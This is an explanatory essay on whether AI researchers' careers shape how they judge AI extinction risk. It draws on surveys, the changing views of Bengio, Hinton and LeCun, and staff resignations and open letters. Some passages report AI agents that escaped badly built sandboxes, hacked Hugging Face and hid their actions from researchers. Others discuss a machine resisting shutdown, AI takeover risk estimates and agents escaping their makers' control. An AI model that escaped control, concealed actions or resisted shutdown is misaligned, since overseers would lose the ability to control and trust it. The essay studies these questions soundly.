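| Field and colleagues, 2025 | Company researchers took the risks of self-improving AI more seriously | No comparison |

Results comparing researchers by employer are inconsistent, and the differences are small. The company group in Field's survey had only about 18 people, so a gap of 0.3 points is not evidence of a real difference. AI safety researchers in the same survey differed much more, averaging 1.57, but people go into AI safety because they are worried.

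Employer is also a poor measure of professional identity. The self-respect of a professor who has worked on neural networks for thirty years may depend far more on AI than that of an engineer who joined a frontier company from a bank last year. It would be better to ask people how much their work matters to their sense of who they are and compare the answers with their estimates of the danger, but none of these studies did so.

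The evidence on seniority is even thinner. About two of the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed thought younger researchers were more concerned about catastrophes, but that was only their impression. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction and had data on respondents' years in the field and citations, so someone could check whether the most established researchers gave lower estimates. However, the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, which limits the number of veterans to compare.

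Researchers' worries about AI differ much more by what they think it will become than by where they work. In O'Donovan's survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named extinction or loss of control as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Like the podcast debates, this suggests that much of the disagreement about danger comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

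Researchers who thought general intelligence was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They may not be the same people who worried about extinction, since 95% of the group named something other than extinction. But refusing to build general intelligence can seem pointless if it is coming anyway, so believing it is inevitable may give people a reason to continue even as it raises their estimate of the danger.

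### Why one answer cannot reveal a motive

Maren and Tomas reached the same estimate by different routes, so both would write 2% on Grace's questionnaire. Even a clear difference between groups would not establish its cause, because prior beliefs and people's decisions to join or leave a group can produce the same pattern as motives.

Suppose a company hires 100 people, half of whom put extinction risk at 2% and half at 20%, for an average of 11%. Over ten years, 10 of the unworried people leave for ordinary reasons, and 30 of the worried ones leave because they are worried. The 60 who remain average 8%. A survey would then show veterans rating the danger lower than new recruits do, as the identity explanation predicts, even though nobody in the company has changed their mind.

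Generations differ too. Someone who began in 2005 entered a field in which few colleagues talked about extinction, while a student who began in 2024 had heard about it before choosing a course. If the older researcher is less worried, his twenty years of work may not be the reason. Surveying the same people every year, including those who leave, would address both problems. It would not identify a motive by itself, since people who change their estimates may have done so because they learned something.

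### Opinions from an earlier stage of AI

AI researchers' expectations can change quickly, and Grace's respondents answered in October 2023 and O'Donovan's in the summer of 2024. In the 2022 edition of Grace's survey, researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, but a year later that date had moved to 2047.

The researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction hardly changed in that year. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. The question set no deadline, so a person could expect powerful AI earlier and still consistently give the same answer. The stable estimates are therefore not necessarily a sign of resistance, although a catastrophe that may come thirteen years sooner leaves less time to prevent it. The two surveys also had different samples.

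In the 2025 interviews, some researchers described AI systems that could handle software tasks of an hour or two, referring to measurements by the nonprofit METR. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. Anyone who said in a 2023 survey that the danger was small because AI was weak would now need a different reason to think so.

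Concern seems to have grown, or people may have become more willing to voice it. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a public warning in July 2026. In September, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. These people chose to speak, and without a random sample of their colleagues we can't tell how many agree with them.

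## Which leading AI researchers changed their minds, and which did not?

Nobody has surveyed the same AI researchers year after year, but a few eminent ones have publicly stated their views at different times. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Each had worked on neural networks for more than thirty years when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Bengio and Hinton now warn about AI, while LeCun says the prospect of extinction does not worry him at all, so a long career in AI is not enough to make people reject warnings about it.

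### A book that changed nothing

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, described his change of mind in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that he began research in 1986 and for most of his career gave no thought to harmful uses, because his laboratory's systems were so far from human ability. When companies took up deep learning, he thought more about its effects on society, but mainly about its benefits for medicine and for fighting climate change.

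In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell warned that a capable machine with an unintended goal would resist correction. Bengio understood the argument and became more aware of a possible existential risk, but he still thought AI was on a good course and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons. He had not taken in what the argument meant for his own career, and continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

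His reasons, which he says are still common in the field, were that human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, that society would benefit long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for a machine whose design was unknown. These reasons let him grant Russell's point without changing anything he did, much as Priya, the untroubled builder, grants a one in ten chance of disaster.

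Bengio's first reaction to ChatGPT was to look for failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes had reassured him. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned better, although its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had also spent over two years on his own method for giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought they lacked. He cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives slightly different figures, with a previous forecast of 20 to 100 years and 95% confidence in the new one, so the numbers are best read as rough impressions.

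Bengio's faith in his own method complicates the idea that professional identity makes people play down the danger. A researcher who is proud of a method has a reason to expect it to work, and in Bengio's case that expectation made powerful AI seem closer.

Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make a capable AI agent controllable. He signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. Accepting the conclusion was painful, he wrote, because people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they tend to push such thoughts away or take comfort in "reassuring arguments". His explanation is very close to Elliot Aronson's version of dissonance theory. In August 2023 he told TIME that the experience was like learning that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

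On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote that he had never said this. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for insiders who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for society, and he meant that he was reconsidering whether his research matched his values. The correction matters to anyone using him as a case study, because revising his plans is different evidence about the effects of professional identity than despairing over his past work would be.

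Yoshua Bengio has changed his work as well as his opinion. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In September 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* reported his call for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. Soon afterwards he briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI agents that had escaped their makers' control. In an open letter that October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked employees of those companies to consider resigning and reported that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

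### What Hinton had thought in 2015

Hinton's earlier opinion is on record because a journalist overheard it. Khatchadourian's New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention* (2015) describes him talking at a conference to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had warned about superintelligent machines. Hinton did not expect AI to be achieved before 2070, and he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, he replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He was probably alluding to Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet", since McNicoll, in *Geoffrey Hinton*, reports that he used to paraphrase that line when people asked him this question, but has stopped.

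In 2015, Hinton expected governments to do harm with AI, and thought machines as intelligent as people were at least half a century away. In 2023, he moved that date closer and added the machines themselves as a source of danger. Fortune (2023) reported that he told MIT Technology Review he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought they were very close to it.

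According to MIT Sloan, Hinton had long assumed that computer models were weaker than the brain. He changed his mind partly because of how digital networks learn. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a model, train each copy on different text, and average the adjustments that each makes to its connections, so that every copy has what all of them learned. In remarks to the BBC quoted in another Fortune (2023) report, Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know at once whatever one of them has learned.

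People can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, because no two brains are wired alike, so they have to explain things in words. Bengio, who adopted Hinton's argument, puts the rate of speech at 39 bits per second. A model with a trillion connections, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits, which would take about 13,000 years to dictate at that rate. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since a sentence can convey an idea without describing anyone's neurons, but computers clearly have a very large advantage. Hinton also noted that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models then had at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 had far more factual knowledge than any one person. He inferred that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain does.

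Engineers had trained copies of networks in parallel for years before 2023, and Hinton knew it. ChatGPT and its rivals added evidence that networks trained this way could hold a conversation and explain a joke, which he had expected to take decades. His argument also shows only that machines may become more intelligent than people. To conclude that they threaten human extinction, he must also claim that they will acquire goals that conflict with ours.

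### Whether leaving Google changed his mind

Hinton was 75 when he left Google. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* says that he told the company he was leaving in March 2023, and that the news came out on 1 May. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering a lot of details.

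By his own account, he changed his mind before he resigned, so leaving can explain why he spoke out but not why he was worried. But the two events were only months apart, and a man already thinking of retiring has less to lose by concluding that his field is dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell how much this contributed to his change of mind.

That month he also told The New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, but he told Lazarus, who interviewed him for The Spectator, that he had no real regrets. Until very recently, he said, the benefits had looked certain and the risks remote, so working on AI had been "a wise decision at the time". A scientist who changes his forecast can conclude that his field has become dangerous without concluding that he did wrong. This may make a new timescale one of the easier reasons for a builder to change his mind.

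His position has hardened since. In 2023 he told Lazarus there was no chance of a pause, because China would not join one. In September 2026 he briefed American senators. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that he also told reporters Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately clever one might decide to get rid of people, while a very clever one would realise nobody had meant that. But he thinks today's systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they have, so even an innocent goal could set one against people.

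In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). By November, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, counted him among those who want to slow AI down quickly. He told her there was "a significant chance" that it would exterminate humanity, and TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reported him saying that people might have been better off never developing it.

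### LeCun's case

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when ChatGPT appeared, said it was not particularly innovative. He has several arguments, and they don't all depend on each other.

His best-known argument, made in 2023, is that language models' mistakes must pile up because the models produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n pieces stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 pieces and about 0.004% for 1,000. By this argument, long chains of reasoning would almost certainly fail, and so would a machine's long-term plan to escape human control.

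The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model can't notice and repair an error. Models now do this routinely, and otherwise they could hardly complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. LeCun has partly adjusted. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). Those are large exceptions here, because an AI would use software to break into computers or to help design its successor.

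LeCun has a better argument about what language models lack. They learn mostly from text and have little grasp of the physical world, which a toddler picks up by watching and touching things. He thinks human-level AI will need "world models", which predict the results of a system's actions, and he left Meta to build them at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In this design, engineers would set the objective and add guardrails, and the system would consider only plans that it predicted would respect both. If this worked, safety would be part of how the system chose its actions and wouldn't depend on training it to refuse bad requests.

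LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that the wish to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. In their view, it evolved in some social animals because it helped them reproduce, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. LeCun also expects progress to come gradually across many fields, so he thinks no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. He expects engineers to improve safety along the way, as they did with jet aircraft, and he told his audience in Seoul that with proper standards AI would be safer than building jets.

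Russell replies to the point about dominance that a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off even with no urge to rule anyone, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The machine also has to interpret guardrails as we intend them. Bengio compares this problem to the law, because societies have tried for centuries to write down what they want and companies still find loopholes. LeCun answers that engineers will find the loopholes and close them one at a time. Most technology becomes safe this way, and his answer is good provided that no early mistake is too large to recover from.

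The dispute turned to a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what they had been asked to do, and that OpenAI had kept them in leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test software. He thought such incidents were entirely preventable. His account may well explain how the agents got out but, as Hinton pointed out, it doesn't explain why they also hid what they were doing from the researchers, since nobody had asked them to.

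Other experienced people agree with LeCun that the warnings go too far. Jerry Kaplan, who has worked in AI since its early commercial days, told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that people should worry about other risks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a more useful comparison because he has criticised deep learning for years and has no reason to protect its good name. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is causing real harm but dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy. So someone can evidently consider near-term extinction unlikely without having spent a career building neural networks. However, Marcus is known for saying that the technology is weaker than it looks, which gives him a different reason to doubt that it could kill everyone.

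It is also hard to tell how LeCun's professional identity has affected his view of the danger. He set out his plan for world models in June 2022, months before ChatGPT, so he didn't invent his doubts about language models to escape the warnings. But he has since staked a company on those doubts, and *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he was raising $1 billion for it. If language models turned out to be enough for human-level AI, the danger would be nearer and his own approach would have lost. Pride in his method could therefore lower his estimate of the danger, whereas Bengio's confidence in his method raised his.

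### Two earlier critics

Some insiders turned against their own work long before modern chatbots existed. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. After Hiroshima he refused to send a copy of that research to an engineer working on guided missiles. The Atlantic published his letter of refusal in January 1947, in which he wrote that he would publish nothing more that could do damage in the hands of militarists.

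In 1960 Wiener gave an early version of the misalignment argument in Science. He wrote that if people use a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Part of his evidence was a draughts-playing program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel published a rebuttal in the same journal that year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions. LeCun said something similar about the Hugging Face agents in 2026.

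Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, finished a program called ELIZA in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions, without understanding what they meant. His secretary had watched him write it for months, but soon after she started using it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists suggested that a hospital computer might use such a program to treat several hundred patients an hour. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should never give computers certain jobs, such as those of a judge or a therapist, even if computers could do them. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book moralistic and incoherent.

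Weizenbaum worried about the effect of computers on human judgement, not about extinction. He may not have changed his mind much. He had already written in his 1966 paper on ELIZA that a program stops seeming magical once someone explains how it works, so he was trying to dispel illusions about computers before the public reaction to ELIZA alarmed him.

Wiener became a critic after seeing how governments used physics, and Weizenbaum after seeing how people used his program, ELIZA. Neither needed to believe that advanced AI was closer than he had thought. Samuel and McCarthy, who were just as committed to the field, disagreed with them, as LeCun now disagrees with Hinton.

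### The same evidence

Professional investment in AI therefore doesn't determine what a person concludes about its dangers. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the identity explanation, that the most committed people are the least able to change. It is weaker evidence against the modest version, that a career leads people to discount the evidence. Bengio changed his mind about four years after reading Russell's argument. Russell, whose career in AI is about as long as Bengio's, had been giving public warnings since the mid-2010s. Bengio's delay may reflect resistance, or he may have been waiting for evidence that the problem was close.

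Two researchers could reasonably have changed their forecasts by very different amounts after ChatGPT. Suppose that in 2021 one of them put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. He thought mastery of language was one of the last obstacles, so he judges a system like GPT-4 to be nine times as likely if human-level AI is close as if it is far off. His odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. A colleague also starts at 10% but has always thought language was the easy part and the physical world the hard part. She judges GPT-4 to be about equally likely either way, so she stays at 10%. Both have used Bayes' rule correctly. The first resembles Bengio, who called the models' command of language completely unexpected, and the second resembles LeCun.

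A change of employer is a poor explanation for why some researchers changed their minds. Bengio was a university professor throughout, and LeCun kept his opinion after leaving Meta. Only Hinton resigned at about the time he changed his mind, and he gave that change as his reason. It may have mattered more that neither Bengio nor Hinton had to give up being a scientist. Bengio moved to research on safe AI, and Hinton had already done the work that later won him a Nobel Prize.

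Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. Their conclusions were not fully independent, since Hinton had been Bengio's mentor and both were reacting to the same few systems, so their agreement is less convincing than it would otherwise be.

### Whether to believe the converts

In 2023 Hinton said he had thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, according to The Milsource's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023). That fits his remark to Bostrom about 2070, made eight years earlier, so on this point he did not invent his past complacency to make his change of mind more dramatic.

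Bengio's explanation of why he was not worried earlier has changed in emphasis. In a 2023 essay he gave mostly intellectual reasons, chiefly that human-level AI seemed far off, and described the attraction of reassuring arguments as a general human weakness. In an October 2026 letter he wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe so that he could keep doing work he loved, and that with ChatGPT the "cognitive dissonance became too much". The essay is probably better evidence, because he wrote it within months of changing his mind, whereas he wrote the letter to persuade AI company employees that they may be making the same mistake and that projects like LawZero need them. Still, the two accounts are compatible, since he already admitted in the essay to looking the other way.

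People also often misjudge their own motives, even when they are honest. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and most of those asked about it denied that it had mattered. Bengio can accurately report that he once felt calm and later felt horror. His claim that motivated reasoning kept him calm is a theory about himself, and he could be overstating or understating the role it played. LeCun could also be wrong when he says that only the technical arguments persuade him.

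## How do people who accept the danger justify carrying on?

By the summer of 2026, hundreds of AI builders had said publicly that their field might be heading for disaster. Most of them, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, kept working in it. They were not simply denying the danger, but their reasons for carrying on may still be poor.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement, had 1,134 signatures on its first day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), a software developer and AI blogger. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the statement is deliberately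 vague about the danger so that people with different views could sign. He quotes harsher criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned about extinction. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, Soares wrote, it would look bad for them to begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

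A signature is therefore a poor guide to how worried a person is. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote on the statement's website that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at the same company, called building machines smarter than people, with no way to keep them under control, "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely. Several signatories justified not simply stopping by saying that no company can do it alone.

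Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all slowed down. But people who think racing could kill them may be in a different game. If they knew that every rival would slow down, they would have little reason to hurry towards something with a one in ten chance of killing their own families. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side would gladly slow down if it could be sure the others would too. Companies in an assurance game mainly need a way to check on each other, whereas companies in a prisoner's dilemma would be tempted to cheat even then. So "we can't stop alone" is a better reason for someone who has also worked for an agreement that would let everyone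 slow down together.

### One who left and three who stayed

Jacob Coxon had signed the statement, and on 8 September he resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

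In a post on X quoted by Calcalist, Coxon explained why people build something they think could kill everyone. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. The OpenAI staff he describes resemble Priya, the imaginary builder who accepts a one in ten chance of disaster and sleeps well, and the Anthropic staff resemble Daniel, who is frightened and has reasons for staying.

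Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and could not know what all of his thousands of colleagues thought, but two senior people there agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. According to Nolan, Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals.

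The contrast with OpenAI has less support. Mowshowitz reproduces a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the July statement, compared with 3% of OpenAI's. That fits what Coxon said, but Anthropic's chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the text, which may have encouraged staff to add their names. Some OpenAI staff have clearly taken the danger to heart. David Clyde, who works on pretraining, as Coxon did, wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown.

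Marks also wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If long careers in AI made people discount the danger, one would expect them to be less concerned. However, this is one man's impression, and some senior people at Anthropic were worried before they became senior. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, worked on AI's risks in 2016, years before he helped found the company.

Coxon resigned because he thought the companies were not acting responsibly. The next day, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, announced out of a similar concern that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent to help oversee safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable,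 but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

### Eight ways to quiet a conscience

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura described eight mechanisms by which people avoid blaming themselves for the harm they do.

Three of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement change how the conduct looks to the person doing it. In moral justification, people believe that the harm serves a worthy end, such as curing cancer or keeping AI out of the hands of dictators. In euphemistic labelling, they give the conduct a milder name, and Soares objects to the phrase "emerging risks" in the July statement for roughly this reason. In advantageous comparison, they compare their conduct with something worse, which for an AI builder is usually a more reckless competitor.

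People can also lose sight of their own part in the harm. They displace responsibility when they see themselves as carrying out a decision made by someone else, such as a chief executive or a government that has chosen not to regulate. They diffuse it when so many people share the work that nobody feels answerable for the result. Large training runs make this easy because hundreds of people each handle a piece.

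A sixth mechanism is to ignore or play down the consequences, as Priya may do. The seventh is to dehumanise the victims, and the eighth is to blame them or to blame circumstances that supposedly left no choice. Dehumanisation fits AI poorly because the potential victims of extinction include the builders and their children. Blaming circumstances fits much better, since so many builders say the race leaves them no choice.

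Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo tested the theory in 2005 among staff at three American prisons that carry out executions. The execution teams justified the death penalty most strongly and accepted the least personal responsibility. The staff who comforted prisoners and families disengaged least. This fits the idea that people adopt the reasons their job requires, but people who already held those views may have been more willing to join the execution teams.

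Evidence about engineers is scarce and less direct. The sociologist Erin Cech followed more than 300 engineering students at four American institutions and reported in 2014 that their concern for public welfare declined during their studies. She attributed this to a "culture of disengagement" in engineering education. Her idea is related to Bandura's, but she did not measure his mechanisms, and her students were not building AI. The computer scientist who told Nathan and Hyams that colleagues saw controlling AI as "somebody else's job" was describing something much closer to displaced responsibility.

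Bandura's list can't show whether a justification is false. A surgeon also believes that the harm she does serves a worthy end, and she is right. Finding out whether an AI builder's reason is an excuse requires looking at the facts it depends on and at what the builder does when those facts change. Rotblat heard several of the same reasons from his colleagues at Los Alamos, and Gusterson found that a weapons laboratory gave its recruits one ready-made, so a justification's age or popularity doesn't show whether it is sound.

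### The normal excuse

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This replaceability argument can be a good one, though. If a company has a hundred applicants who are nearly as able as the person it hires, her refusal would matter only as much as the difference in ability between her and the next applicant.

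How much that is depends on who the next person is and where she comes from. Hiring a replacement from a rival slows the rival down, while hiring someone who would otherwise have worked on vaccines sets back vaccine research. The argument also leaves out the other effects of refusing. Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could presumably hire another pretraining researcher, but that would not undo the attention the post received.

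The argument also works only for one person at a time. Mowshowitz reproduces a count of 546 people at Anthropic who had signed the July statement by the evening it came out, including the company's chief science officer and head of pretraining. Each of them might be right that resigning alone would change little, but if they all resigned together, the company could not replace them for a long time. Bengio's October call for employees to consider resigning makes more sense as an appeal to a group than to one engineer.

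Some people reject the argument whatever the numbers are, because they think it is wrong to take part in a grave harm even when refusing would not prevent it. Bethe came close to this view when he said that refusing would have saved only his own soul, but he did not think that was enough.

One sign that people are using replaceability as an excuse is that they bring it up selectively. For example, an engineer may tell a friend who asks about extinction that anyone could do her job, then contradict herself when she asks for a promotion by saying that nobody else could have done it.

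### A millionth either way

Daniel's first reason for staying was that someone less careful would take his place. Companies make a similar argument, and Amodei (2026) makes the fullest case for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger depends on how people build AI. A careful company can publish safety methods for others to adopt and attract talented people who care about safety, which pushes competitors to improve, a process he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

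Amodei denies that the idea means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which is close to how Coxon described the company. But in the same essay, one reason he gives against stopping is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so a race is still part of his case. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

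A worked example shows how much depends on that concession. Leila, an engineer, is thinking of joining a careful company. She believes that an extra year of preparation would cut the chance of human extinction by 3.5 percentage points. A year has 8,760 hours, so each hour of preparation would cut the risk by about 4 in a million. She expects her work to bring dangerous systems forward by an hour, which adds 4 in a million to the risk. She also expects to improve the company's safety practices, some of which others will copy, and she thinks this will lower the risk by 5 in a million. By her estimates, joining would lower the risk by 1 in a million overall. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 lives saved on average.

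Suppose instead that her effect on safety lowers the risk by 4 in a million rather than 5, and that she speeds things up by 75 minutes rather than 60. The speedup then adds 5 in a million to the risk, so joining raises it by 1 in a million overall, which means 8,000 more deaths on average. Nobody could measure either quantity precisely enough to tell these cases apart, and the true figures could easily be ten times larger or smaller.

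Leila might reply that she is replaceable. Suppose the next candidate would do 80% as much as she would, both in speeding up the work and in making it safer. Then only a fifth of each effect is hers, so on her second set of figures she adds 1 in a million to the risk and takes off 0.8. Joining is still slightly harmful. If she discounts only the harm, she adds 1, takes off 4, and concludes that joining is clearly good. People are prone to this mistake because they readily believe that anyone could write their code but few would have their scruples. That belief is occasionally true, but Leila would need evidence about the other candidates.

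So someone who wants the job can reach the answer she wants without any arithmetic error by choosing 5 and 60 instead of 4 and 75. An outsider who already distrusts AI companies can just as easily choose 4 and 75.

A better test is whether the person has said what would make them stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is more than many people in his position have said, but he doesn't say what observation would lead Anthropic to that belief. Hubinger already thinks the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and it is still building. It would mean more to say that Anthropic will not train its next model if, for example, outside evaluators catch the current one deceiving its overseers more than a stated number of times.

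It also matters whether the person can come to think better of rivals. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If someone treats everything a competitor does as further proof of its recklessness, nothing the competitor does can weaken their case for racing against it.

### Safety work from inside

Marks says he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research there will reduce the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. This is a stronger reason than replaceability for someone whose work does not make models more capable. A safety researcher inside a frontier AI company can study the strongest models before anyone else and raise the alarm while there is still time to change them.

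However, safety work is harder to separate from capability work than the job titles suggest. Training a model to follow people's wishes makes it less likely to do something terrible and easier to sell. Christiano helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, which made them better behaved and much more useful as chatbots. Safety researchers can also make a dangerous project more respectable.

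The current plan for alignment makes it even harder to separate safety work from capability work. Marks writes that researchers have ways to nudge models towards better behaviour but nothing that aligns them robustly. The plan, as far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment research to align their successors. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also argues that making future AI safer will take more powerful AI. If that is right, nearly any advance in capability can count as safety work, and a builder who believes it could justify carrying on whatever happened. Pachocki does not use the argument this way, since he also favours binding rules that would slow every company down.

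The case for staying inside also depends on whether the company listens. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure around it. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, but he worried about what the race would do to the company later.

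An insider could check this by trying to name a decision that went differently because of her. After three years, she might be able to point to a model the company released late or an experiment it dropped. If she can't think of one, she may be staying for some other reason, perhaps because she likes the work and her colleagues. The check is imperfect because a manager who knows she would object may avoid a bad idea without her ever hearing about it.

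Christiano wrote that joining the board was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That gives outsiders a way to judge him. He has since become more alarmed in public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported in November that he had more than doubled his September estimate of the risk for the coming year. Asked about the companies' work on better algorithms, he answered that "they should stop that right now". Two months on the board evidently did not lead him to play down the danger, though he may turn out to have little influence there.

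### The price of waiting

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On this view, people who want to delay AI are asking patients to die who might have lived.

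About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI could prevent a third of those deaths, every year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of everyone alive. Delaying a year would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Leila thinks a year would lower it by 3.5 points, saving 280 million lives on average, so by her figures the delay is well worth it. Someone who thinks a year would lower it by only a tenth of a point, saving 8 million lives on average, should want to go ahead. This calculation leaves out people not yet born, and counting them would strengthen the case for delay enormously.

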